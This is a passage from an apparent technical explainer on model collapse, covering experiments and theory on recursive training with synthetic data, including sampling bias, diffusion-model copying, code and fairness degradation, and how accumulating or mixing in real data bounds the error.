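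Networks won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because real prompts bring back some variety in every generation and a chain that restarts from a pretrained base model can recover tokens that the last round of text lacked. But experiments confirm the effect within one generation. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, continue the openings of human-written biographies at four temperatures. At the low temperatures, the continuations had a much less varied vocabulary than the human texts. Variety came close to the human level at 0.9 and exceeded it at 1.2.

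Proskurina and colleagues also compared the meanings of the continuations with those of the human biographies, using numerical representations from a second model. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 came closest to the human text, while at 1.2 the continuations drifted further away, so more variety did not always make the text more human-like. At low temperatures, the continuations also stayed closer to their openings than human writers do. Each temperature therefore introduces its own error, and a chain with a fixed temperature repeats that error in every generation.

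### Biased sampling in image generators

Image generators have settings that, like a low temperature, improve quality but reduce variety. Alemohammad and colleagues call this effect sampling bias, and a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of their work also uses the term "cherry-picking".

Alemohammad and colleagues trained several kinds of image generator, with and without sampling bias, in a fully synthetic loop (the replace regime) and in two loops that included real images. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that have a generated counterpart.

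In "Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD", Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough fresh real data in every generation, later models are "doomed to have their quality (precision) or diversity (recall) progressively decrease", and that the decline becomes noticeable within a few generations. Quality and diversity need not fall together. Biased sampling gives up recall to gain precision, so a loop that uses it can keep producing convincing images while covering less and less of the real range, and someone looking at the images one at a time might not notice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disputed the extrapolation that later models are "doomed".

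The bias can also come from the training method, as it does with the maximum likelihood estimate of a bell curve's variance. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) extends the point to deep generative models, with experiments indicating that biased estimates speed up the loss of diversity and that removing the bias slows it. A loop of trained networks would therefore still be biased even if each network were sampled faithfully.

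Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, tested diffusion models with classifier-free guidance, a setup now common in image generation. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image in many small steps, and guidance pushes each step harder towards the requested label than the model's own probabilities would. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even modest guidance soon made the images within each class nearly identical. This happened even though the chain trained on a mixture of real and older synthetic images. After eight generations, the guided chain still had a better FID than the unguided one, 66.2 against 74.4. The guided digits were clearer, which apparently affected the score more than the lost variety did.

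### From new images to copies

The main experiment by Shi and colleagues concerns a different kind of failure, in which the model copies its training images. They trained a diffusion model with about 16 million parameters from scratch in every generation, under the replace regime, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each generated image, they measured the distance to the most similar image in the model's training set. An average distance close to zero means the model is copying rather than producing new images.

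With 32,768 real photographs at the start, the first models produced new images of good quality. The distance between generated images and training images then shrank almost exponentially, and within several generations the models could only copy. Models trained from smaller starting sets began copying sooner, and with 1,024 photographs even the first model copied. The training images after the first generation were synthetic, so later models were reproducing their predecessors' images rather than real photographs.

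Diffusion models copy their training images when the dataset is very small. Earlier research on CIFAR-10 put the limit for copying at around 500 images, with new images appearing reliably above about 16,000. In the loop, the number of images stayed the same across generations, so size alone could not explain the change. Shi and colleagues suspected that the images carried less and less information. They estimated the entropy of each training set, a measure of how spread out it is, from the distances between neighbouring images. Entropy fell steadily and predicted copying well, with a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance score across all dataset sizes. The variance of the training set predicted copying much less well.

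The bell-curve theory does not describe this kind of decline. A plot of the images after 21 generations shows many tight clusters spread over about the same area as before, but the space between the clusters has emptied. Someone who monitored only the variance would have seen little change.

Shi and colleagues name finite samples, errors in training and sampling, and the model's own bias only as possible causes of the fall in entropy. Once copying has started, the theory of resampling suggests how the loop would continue. A model that only copies its training images at random behaves like the word table, with each image as a word that occurs once, so the next set of the same size would leave out about 37% of them.

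As a remedy, the team chose training images that lie far apart from one another. In one loop that mixed real and synthetic images, FID after eight generations was 44.7 with this method and 75.7 without it. The method may work partly because it brings back real data. In a similar loop on photographs of faces, real images made up 65% of the eighth training set, compared with 12.5% under random selection.

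### Narrower text and broken code

A model can also predict well on average while the text it produces becomes more uniform. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They used OPT-350M, a larger relative of the model in the *Nature* experiment, because the smaller one produced too much noise over the generations. They trained chains of six models, each starting from a fresh copy of the base model. The first trained on human-written text, and each later model trained only on its predecessor's output.

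The team repeated the experiment on three tasks that leave the model different amounts of freedom:

- summarising news articles, where the article largely determines the summary
- completing abstracts of computational linguistics papers from the title and first sentence
- writing stories

They measured diversity of vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. For vocabulary, they used measures such as the share of distinct words and word sequences. For meaning, they used the average distance between numerical representations of the sentences. For sentence structure, they converted each sentence into a diagram of its grammatical relations and compared the diagrams.

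Diversity fell consistently over the generations, and it fell most in creative tasks. This may be because a news article is real data that constrains its summary in every generation, whereas the opening of a story constrains the continuation very little. The less the prompt determines, the more the output depends on tendencies the model inherited from its predecessors.

Programming is a harsher test, because a program either works or fails. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran five generations with four code models. In each generation the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and 5,000 of these programs were the data for the next 3,000 training steps. Song and colleagues then measured how often a generated solution passed all the tests in two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Without any filtering of the programs, the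 results were:

| Model | HumanEval+ at the start | After 5 generations | MBPP+ at the start | After 5 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 29.4% | 1.9% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 49.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 58.2% | 8.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 21.4% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest model at the start, lost almost 90% of its HumanEval+ score. These losses are far larger than in the OPT-125M experiment. One reason may be that each generation continued from the weights of the last, so damage could accumulate. Another may be that a single wrong token can break a program but hardly affects an average over all tokens. The starting scores were measured on the pretrained models before any fine-tuning, so the drop includes any harm that 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs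 would do even if people had written the programs.

By the fifth generation, only 33.4% of the unfiltered programs from Qwen2.5-Coder passed an execution check. When the team accepted only programs that compiled, which can still be incorrect, the figure rose to 89.8%, but the model's scores still fell well below the starting level.

Song and colleagues also had the models judge their own programs, and they argue that self-review ends up approving everything. They prove that a reviewer has no effect on training if it gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write. But in their experiments, self-review gave three of the four models their highest final score on HumanEval+, though two of these three did better on MBPP+ with no review. Every filtered chain ended below its starting point.

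### Social bias and rare classes

Proskurina and colleagues ran a loop of five generations on the same biographies that showed the effect of temperature. The training set contained 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. In one version, Qwen2.5-0.5B received the first 30 tokens of a biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9. The average biography has about 78 tokens, so roughly two fifths of the text remained human-written. In the other version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones as examples.

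The main measure was a score based on how much more often the model named the right profession for men than for women, or the reverse, with zero meaning no difference. When each generation continued from the last one's weights and completed real openings, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, with a peak of 20.4 in the fourth generation. The changes followed existing stereotypes. The model became better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors. Systematic bias is a more likely explanation than sampling drift. All the chains used the same temperature, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from decoding.

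Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual measures of performance do, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but they computed it on each generation's own training data. The improvement shows that synthetic biographies are easier to predict, and is little evidence of how well the model predicts real ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's score dropped from 42.1% to 32.1%. The first generation supports the claim better, because the gender gap had already grown to 15.8 while the MMLU score had barely changed.

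The other chains were less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, roughly where it had started. By then MMLU was down to 24.6%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. The gap probably shrank because the model had become worse at recognising professions in general. In chains that restarted from the same model each time, the gap still widened, to between 17.9 and 18.9, but MMLU fell by only three to five points. Carrying over the weights seems to harm general ability more than fairness.

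A loop can also keep producing examples of a rare class while losing the typical ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing, mostly T-shirts, with 20% handbags. Each training set contained only 128 images, a mixture of fresh real ones and output from the previous model, so this was not a pure replace loop. A bag counted as typical if a classifier rated it at least as bag-like as the median real bag.

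In one experiment, 72 of the 128 images were real, and the team added noise to the model's internal representation of each synthetic image. After six generations, the share of output that the classifier labelled as bags was stable at more than a fifth. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, compared with 82% in chains without the noise. The noise had turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier took for bags, and had made many of the real-looking bags less typical.

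Even without noise, chains failed more often when their training sets contained fewer real images. Zhang and colleagues counted a chain as a failure if the typical bags had lost more than half of their original share after six generations. The failure rate was 8.9% with 72 real images per training set and 42.2% with 8, which is close to the replace regime.

The team also compared ten kinds of generative model on simple two-dimensional data with a rare cluster. The choice of sampler greatly affected the share of outliers among samples on the rare side. By the sixth generation, that share was 47.4% with DDIM, a fast sampler for diffusion models that adds no randomness during sampling, compared with 13.9% with the standard random sampler and 12.5% with a shortened version of DDIM.

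This comparison tested whether training many models for one generation can predict the state of a chain after six. For nine of the ten kinds of model, the predicted risk of losing the core of the rare cluster was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. These models' errors depended mainly on how many rare examples were in their training sets, and hardly on how many generations had come before. For standard DDIM, the prediction was off by 16.4 points, because its outliers entered the next training set and led to more outliers. Single-generation tests can therefore reveal a steady bias, but they miss errors that compound across generations.

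## Replacing real data compared with adding to it

Most of the chains described so far discarded their real data after the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspected that this, rather than the use of synthetic data itself, was the main cause of the decline. They tested three kinds of model in chains that replaced the earlier data and in chains that added to it. They also compared the two approaches mathematically for linear regression.

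### Chains trained on children's stories

The team trained its language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so these data are real only in the sense that no model in the loop produced them. The models were a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and three Llama-2 models with 12, 42 and 126 million. Each started from random weights and made one pass through its training set. The OPT-125M experiment instead used a pretrained model, which brought knowledge of ordinary text into every generation.

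Each model then generated a new dataset the size of TinyStories, at a temperature of 1. The test losses (cross-entropy on held-out stories) were:

| Model | First model | Fourth model, replace | Fourth model, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama-2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama-2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama-2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

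The main chains ran for five generations, but the team continued the GPT-2 replace chain to the tenth model. That model had a loss of 2.91, or a perplexity of about 18, up from about 6.

In the accumulate condition, the loss fell below its starting value, more likely because of extra training than because the synthetic stories taught the models something. The fourth model made its single pass through a dataset four times as large as the first model's. In one variant, the team started with only a fifth of TinyStories, and the first model's loss was 2.56. The fourth accumulate model reached 2.28, but a first model that made three passes over the same real stories reached 1.99 in fewer training steps.

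Dataset size doesn't fully explain why replacing data did worse than accumulating it. The control chain's training sets were wholly synthetic but grew as fast as the accumulated ones. Its fourth GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.18, lower than the 2.39 with ordinary replacement but still higher than the first model's. Varying how long the first model trained made no qualitative difference.

### Molecules and faces

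The other two experiments support the same ranking of the regimes, but their curves look different. One used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. The team trained it on 40,000 shapes and ran eight generations. Under accumulate, the test loss stayed roughly constant. Under replace, it jumped with the first model trained on synthetic data and barely rose after that. If random error from finite samples were the main cause, each generation should add about as much error as the one before. A single jump looks more like the expressivity error described earlier, which is added only once.

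The image experiment used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. To generate a new image, the network decodes a list of random numbers. The real data were face photographs from the CelebA collection, and each model generated about 163,000 synthetic faces. When synthetic faces replaced the earlier training data, test loss rose quickly, and the models eventually produced variations on a single face.

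When synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it, the VAEs' test loss also rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. However, the same model could accurately reconstruct real photographs of people with glasses or hats. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that these details now take up a smaller part of the space from which the model draws random numbers to generate a face, so it rarely produces them.

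The abstract's phrase "avoids model collapse" fits the language models and GeoDiff better than the VAEs, for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that accumulation slows collapse. They also mention contrary evidence from Gonzalo Martínez's group, which in 2023 found rapid deterioration under accumulation with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset. They interpret those results as showing collapse only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the dataset already contained.

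### Why the regression error stays bounded

Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly what accumulation does. The task is to predict a number from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The real data are T examples generated with the true weights w\*, plus random noise of variance σ² in each answer. Fitting the weights by least squares gives w\* + e₁, where e₁ is the error that the noise causes. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared error of the fitted weights is

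σ²d / (T − d − 1)

This is also the model's test error beyond the unavoidable noise. It grows with the noise and the number of weights, and shrinks with the number of examples.

To make synthetic data, the loop takes the same inputs, computes the answers with the fitted weights, and adds fresh noise of the same variance. A fit to this new block alone returns the previous weights plus a new error, e₂. Under replace the process repeats, so the weights of the nth model are

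w\* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors come from independent noise, so their variances add, and the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this.

Under accumulate, the nth model trains on n blocks that all have the same inputs, and least squares then gives the plain average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 blocks average to the weights of the previous model. The new block gives those weights plus eₙ and counts for one nth of the average, so each generation moves the weights by only eₙ/n. Starting from the first model, this gives

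w\* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

Dividing an error by i divides its variance by i². The expected squared error therefore equals the first model's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The replace chain with growing synthetic datasets lies between the two. Its nth model trains on n times as much data, which divides the variance of the new error by n, but it keeps the whole of its predecessor's error. The multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of n. With 32 inputs, 100 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared errors are:

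| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing synthetic datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 4.78 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 47.8 | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.79 |

The ranking agrees with the TinyStories runs, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' simulations of the regression chains matched the formulas almost perfectly.

### The first model's error remains

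In the formula for accumulate, later errors shrink as the dataset grows, but the first model's error, e₁, always appears in full. It accounts for more than 60% of the expected squared error at every generation, because it contributes 1 to a multiplier that never exceeds 1.645. If the first model estimates a weight as 2.3 when the true value is 2, every later model's estimate will also be 2.3 on average.

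The real data don't move the estimated weight back towards 2, because fitting them gave 2.3 originally and gives the same answer again. The synthetic blocks can't correct the error either, since they were generated by models whose weights were already wrong. Accumulation therefore keeps later models near the first one, which is close to the truth only if the original dataset was large enough.

The training loop has no stable fixed point, at the true weights or anywhere else, because any set of weights reproduces itself on average. Suppose an accident shifts one weight of the tenth model by 0.1 but leaves the accumulated data unchanged. That model's output makes up one eleventh of the next training set, so all later models are off by about 0.009, an error that neither grows nor disappears.

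Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove when a bell curve fitted to accumulating data converges to the true one. Each generation adds a batch that may contain newly collected real data, and the model treats all the data alike. For each generation, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data accumulated so far. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if these products add up to infinity. In the ordinary accumulate regime, no batch contains new real data, so the sum is zero and the error never goes away.

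They also show that the error of the fitted average is never more than twice the first model's, whatever the batch sizes. The π²/6 figure applies when all batches are equal. Splitting the same synthetic data into many tiny batches brings the multiplier closer to 2, because more of the data then come from a model that has already drifted.

### How far the π²/6 result extends

Dey and Donoho (2024) show in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the bound also holds for a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories. Critics had questioned whether it would hold beyond the special case of linear regression. With enough data, the error of a well-behaved estimate is nearly a sum of small independent contributions, one from each example, and each model depends almost linearly on its predecessor. The chain then behaves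 like the linear regression chain, whatever the original model looked like.

The result can be expressed as statistical efficiency, which compares a chain with a model trained only on real data. In the large-sample limit, an accumulate chain of any length is as accurate as a model trained on at least 60% of the chain's real examples. A replace chain at generation G is only as accurate as a model trained on 1/G of them. With 10,000 real examples, the hundredth model would be as accurate as one trained on roughly 6,100 real examples under accumulate and 100 under replace. The same factors apply to the expected excess in cross-entropy.

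The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution, that the inputs come from a known, unchanging distribution, and that any systematic error in the estimate becomes negligible at large sample sizes. Dey and Donoho argue that the setting is still relevant to neural networks because the last layer of many of them is a logistic model on top of learned features. But this argument covers only the last layer, and their theory keeps the features fixed across generations.

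They tested this by training logistic models on features that four pretrained image networks extracted from CIFAR-10. Test loss rose both when synthetic data replaced the real data and when it was added to it, but more slowly when it was added. The slow rise is consistent with the bound, which allows some increase, but loss that grows without bound could also rise slowly at first. The dataset was too large for standard fitting software, so the fits may also contain training errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

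The limit also requires the sample size to go to infinity while the number of generations stays fixed. Guarantees for finite samples are harder to obtain. According to Turgeman and Tirer, the bound that Barzilai and Shamir prove in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) applies to finite samples under accumulation, but only for a limited number of generations that depends on the sample size.

### Bell curves and larger language models

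Kazdan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Gerstgrasser's, repeated the comparison on the three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. For a bell curve refitted to an accumulating pile, the expected variance in generation k falls by a fraction of only 1/(k²n), where n is the number of samples per generation. The maximum likelihood estimate under replace loses 1/n every time. Because the accumulate losses shrink so fast, their combined effect has a limit, and the expected variance settles at

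sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times the original. With 10 samples per generation the loop keeps 84% of the variance, with 100 samples 98%, and with 1,000 samples 99.8%.

The variance the curve loses becomes error in its average. When new data is added to the old, the expected squared error of the average ends at 16% of the original variance with 10 samples and 1.6% with 100. The first model's error with 100 samples is 1%, so the error again grows by a factor of about 1.64. When new data replaces the old, the maximum likelihood estimate with 100 samples gives an expected squared error of about 63% of the original variance after 100 generations, approaching 100% with further generations. With the unbiased estimate, which loses no variance on average, the error grows without limit.

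The theorem covers one dimension. In simulations with up to 100 dimensions and 100 generations, the average and variance levelled off quickly when data accumulated. When new data replaced the old, the average drifted and the variance collapsed.

Kazdan and colleagues tested a third setting, fine-tuning, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The real data were about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia published for training models to follow instructions. Over ten generations, test loss on real examples rose when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data. This extends the TinyStories result to bigger models and to instruction-following data, but only for fine-tuning, in which each model starts with everything it learned in pretraining.

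### Adding data without a larger training budget

Kazdan and colleagues consider accumulation more realistic than replacement, since publishing new web pages doesn't delete old ones. But accumulation takes more training compute with each generation, so they also tested accumulate-subsample, which trains each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

They compared the three regimes in the three settings above and in two others, linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, test loss under accumulate-subsample was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace. It usually levelled off, whereas under replace it usually seemed to grow without limit.

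Dey and Donoho found the same order when they simulated the limiting process a million times for 100 generations, but they couldn't tell whether the middle curve, for subsampling, had converged or was still growing slowly. For the average of a bell curve and large samples, a short calculation shows that it converges. Accumulating adds one new random error per generation, from the noise in the synthetic batch. Subsampling adds a second, because the model's training sample differs by chance from the accumulated data. Both errors enter the accumulated data with a weight that shrinks as the data grows, so their total effect remains finite. The expected squared error under subsampling is 1.75 times the first model's in the second generation, 2.65 times in the tenth, and about 2.93 times in the limit, which is nearly twice the limit for full accumulation.

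Keeping all earlier data also changes what happens to rare words. In the word-table loop under replace, a word that occurs once in the real text has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Under accumulate it can't disappear, because every training set includes the real text, and the chance that no further copies have been added after ten rounds is about 5%. Under accumulate-subsample, an individual model may well miss the word, but it stays in the accumulated data, where a later model can pick it up again. The loop can't get permanently stuck on one repeated word, because the other words remain available.

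### Errors that repeat in every generation

All these bounds depend on errors that cancel out on average. The previous section described several that don't, such as those from decoding settings. As an illustration, suppose that every fit in the regression loop is off by the same amount b in the same direction, on top of the random errors. Under replace the nth model is off by nb. Under accumulate the new error again counts for only one nth of the pile, so the total is

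b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The variances of random errors add up, so the relevant sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which is finite. Errors in the same direction add up directly, so the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit.

| Generation | Bias under replace | Bias under accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b |
| 10 | 10b | 2.9b |
| 100 | 100b | 5.2b |
| 1,000 | 1,000b | 7.5b |

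The bias grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 10b. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as test error that grows without limit, and this loop meets that definition. In a chain of ten models, though, the last model's bias is about three times the first's, and whether that matters depends on b.

Kazdan and colleagues found a real case of this slow divergence in kernel density estimation, a simple method for learning the shape of a distribution. It places a small bump of fixed width on every data point and adds up the bumps. The method generates a new point by picking a data point at random and shifting it by a random amount drawn from the bump, so every round spreads the data out a little more. If the bump has variance h², the variance of the model's distribution increases by h² per generation under replace. Under accumulate, the total increase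 after n generations is h² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), the same sum as in the illustration.

If the bump placed on each data point has a fixed width, the test loss provably diverges whether synthetic data replace the real data or are added to them, though very slowly when they are added. In runs of 100 generations, the loss stayed fairly stable when data accumulated, and in some runs it fell because the new points filled gaps between the real ones. Statisticians normally make the bumps narrower as the data grow, and with the usual rule the total spread stays finite when data accumulate. Narrowing the bumps works because the error shrinks from one generation to the next. A fixed decoding temperature, by contrast, introduces the same distortion however much data accumulates.

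How fast the pile grows also matters. If each generation adds twice as much synthetic data as the pile already holds, the new batch always makes up two thirds of the training set. The bias then grows by two thirds of b each generation, almost as fast as when new data replaces the old. Random errors would not explain a rapid decline here, because larger batches make them smaller. Systematic bias might therefore explain why Martínez's group saw collapse at this growth rate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

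Biased sampling can also reduce variety under accumulate. In the first section's example, a bell curve is sampled with 70% of its fitted variance. Under replace, the tenth model has 4% of the original variance. Under accumulate, the earlier data dilutes each narrow batch, and if sampling noise is negligible, the tenth model keeps 55%, the hundredth 28% and the thousandth 14%. The variance still goes to zero, but the decline keeps slowing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern under accumulate for loops that keep only the samples closest to some target. Diversity fell rapidly at first and then declined slowly for a long time.

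Test loss does not always reveal such a decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran their GPT-2 chain at a low temperature of 0.3. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, test loss reached 5.82 in the fourth generation and 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000, in the tenth. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as the 1.74 at a temperature of 1.

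An idealised calculation suggests why the loss hardly changed. A quarter of the fourth model's training set is real stories. A model that fitted this mixture perfectly would give each real story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of real stories would. This raises the loss by at most 1.39 per story (the natural logarithm of 4), or about 0.007 per token for a story of 200 tokens. For the hundredth model, the increase would still be at most 0.023 per token. Yet about three quarters of the stories the fourth model generates would resemble the narrow synthetic ones.

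The VAEs that could reconstruct glasses but rarely generated them behaved similarly. For the language models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues report test loss and a few sample stories but no measure of diversity. Their results are good evidence that accumulation preserves a model's ability to predict real text, but much weaker evidence that it preserves variety in the model's output.

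## How the share of real data decides where the loop settles

Under accumulation, real data enter the loop only once, and nothing later corrects the first model's error. In other loops, every training set contains some real data, which pull each new model part of the way back towards the real distribution. A larger share of real data pulls each model further back, so the loop settles closer to that distribution.

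### Mixing as a restoring force

An idealised loop shows how the pull works. Take some quantity that the model has to learn, such as average height, and let the deviation be the gap between the model's value and the real one. A share γ of every training set is real, and the rest comes from the latest model. Each round of training and sampling also adds the same bias b. The real items have no deviation and the synthetic ones have the model's, so

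deviation next = (1 − γ) × deviation now + b

Suppose the share of real data, γ, is 10% and the bias added in each generation, b, is 0.2 cm. If one model is 1 cm too tall, the next is 1.1 cm too tall, because the real data remove 0.1 cm and the bias adds 0.2 cm. If one model is 3 cm too tall, the next is 2.9 cm too tall. The two effects balance at 2 cm. In general, they balance where γ times the deviation equals b, so the loop has a fixed point at b/γ. The fixed point is stable. In this example, a tenth of any extra deviation disappears in each generation, and half of it is gone after about seven.

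Without real data there is no pull and no fixed point. Starting from a deviation of zero, the loop develops like this:

| Real share γ | Deviation after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10b | 100b | none |
| 1% | 9.6b | 63b | 100b |
| 10% | 6.5b | 10b | 10b |
| 50% | 2b | 2b | 2b |

In a chain of ten models, 1% real data has almost the same effect as none. It gives the loop a limit, but that limit is far off. With 10% the limit is much closer, which fits the small decline in the OPT-125M runs that kept a tenth of the original text.

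Random errors also stay bounded. If each generation adds random error with variance s, the total variance approaches s/(γ(2 − γ)), where γ is the share of real data. That is about 50 times s with 1% real data, 5.3 times s with 10% and 1.3 times s with 50%.

The same pattern holds when biased sampling narrows the distribution. In the earlier example of a bell curve sampled with 70% of its fitted variance, the fitted variance settles at 27% of the original if a tenth of each training set is real, and at 77% if half is.

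In the word-table loop, real data brings lost words back. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses a table in which each new word comes from the real distribution with some probability and from the current model otherwise. A word that has dropped out of the table can therefore still be drawn in any later generation. The loop can't get stuck on a single word, and each word's share fluctuates around its real value, or around its value in the real dataset if the loop reuses the same one every time.

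### The number of real items

The share of real data limits bias, but for random errors the number of real items matters more. Suppose each training set holds m real items and a much larger number M of synthetic ones, each with variance σ². Each generation's sampling noise then has a variance of about σ²/M, and the real share is about m/M. For a small share, the formula above divides the noise variance by twice the share, which gives σ²/(2m). M cancels out because additional synthetic data reduce the noise and weaken the pull of the real data in the same proportion.

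For heights with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a loop that receives 100 new real heights per generation typically keeps its average within about 0.5 cm of the truth, whether it adds ten thousand synthetic heights or ten million. With one real height per generation, the typical error is 5 cm. The bias, however, settles at b/γ, or about bM/m, so it grows with every synthetic height added.

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) concluded from this kind of calculation that a single outside data point per generation can be enough to prevent collapse, however much synthetic data each generation uses. They studied exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the word table. Without outside data, and with maximum likelihood fitting, their loops end in absorbing states, as the word-table loop does. With outside data, the loop can instead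 settle into a stationary distribution, in which the parameters keep fluctuating but their long-run frequencies stay the same.

The result also held in an Ising model, which describes small magnets that each point up or down. With ten magnets, 50 synthetic samples and one outside data point per generation, the loop ran for ten million generations without collapsing. A prior on the parameters also prevented collapse. In a Poisson model, which describes counts of random events, an exponential prior didn't help and the average count still fell to zero, but one outside point per generation prevented this.

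The stationary distribution is wide, however. Its formula implies that a model given m outside points per generation is about as uncertain as one fitted once to 2m real points. With one outside point per generation, the model avoids collapse but is only about as accurate as one fitted to two real points. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind their analysis assumes.

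### Rare contexts in a language model

Language models learn what follows a given context, so the relevant sample size is the number of times each context occurs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple model that keeps a separate table of next tokens for each context. In the paper, total collapse means that one token has all the probability in a context.

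In a fully synthetic loop, each context behaves like its own small word table, so total collapse is certain, after a time roughly proportional to how often the context occurs in each training set. If a context occurs only 20 times, sampling drift could therefore remove the variety in the words that follow it within a few dozen generations, even though drift is negligible for common words in a corpus of billions of tokens. The effect is probably weaker in practice because a neural network shares information between similar contexts.

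Seddik and colleagues then kept N real examples of the context in every training set and added n synthetic ones from the latest model. They derived an exact formula for diversity, again the chance that two generated tokens differ. With 100 real examples, the first model has on average 99% of the original diversity, and diversity never falls below about 98.5%, however many synthetic examples the loop adds. With ten real examples, the first model averages 90% and the minimum is about 86%.

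Yet the paper concludes that the synthetic data should be "exponentially smaller" than the real data to keep later models close to the first one. That is sufficient, but far stricter than necessary. The advice comes from a different theorem, which gives an upper bound on the distance between the models. The bound grows very fast with the amount of synthetic data and soon exceeds 2, the largest value the distance can take. Above 2 it provides no information, so it is not evidence of collapse. In one of the paper's simulated settings, with 100 real examples and 52 possible tokens, the diversity formula implies an average distance of at most about 0.5 for any amount of synthetic data.

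Their simulations also show that old synthetic data can't replace real data. When each model trained on output from the last few models, collapse was only delayed, because the real data had dropped out of the window. When models trained on random samples from all earlier generations, including the real data, the distance levelled off quickly. Only one of 100 runs reached total collapse within 500 generations, although each model trained on only ten examples.

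The team repeated the two main regimes with a small GPT-2-style network that predicted one character at a time. They first trained a network on Shakespeare and treated its output as the real distribution. The distance from the first model kept growing when later models trained only on synthetic text, but stayed stable when the training data included real text.

### Giving real data extra weight

If developers can tell real items from synthetic ones, they can also weight them differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) works out the best weights for several statistical models. In its main setting, each generation receives new real data and combines them with output from the previous model. If the two amounts are equal, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. (One sentence in the paper assigns this weight to the synthetic data, but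 the calculation for an average gives it to the real data.)

The table below extends that calculation to larger amounts of synthetic data. It shows the long-run squared error of an average, where 1 is the error of a model trained only on one generation's real data.

| Synthetic items per real item | Error with equal weights per item | Best total weight for real data | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
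| 1 | 0.67 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |

All these errors are below 1, so the loop beats a model trained only on the newest real data. The synthetic data help because they carry information from earlier real data that the loop has discarded. With equal weights, adding more synthetic data soon stops helping, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* also reports only limited gains from adding more to a naive mixture.

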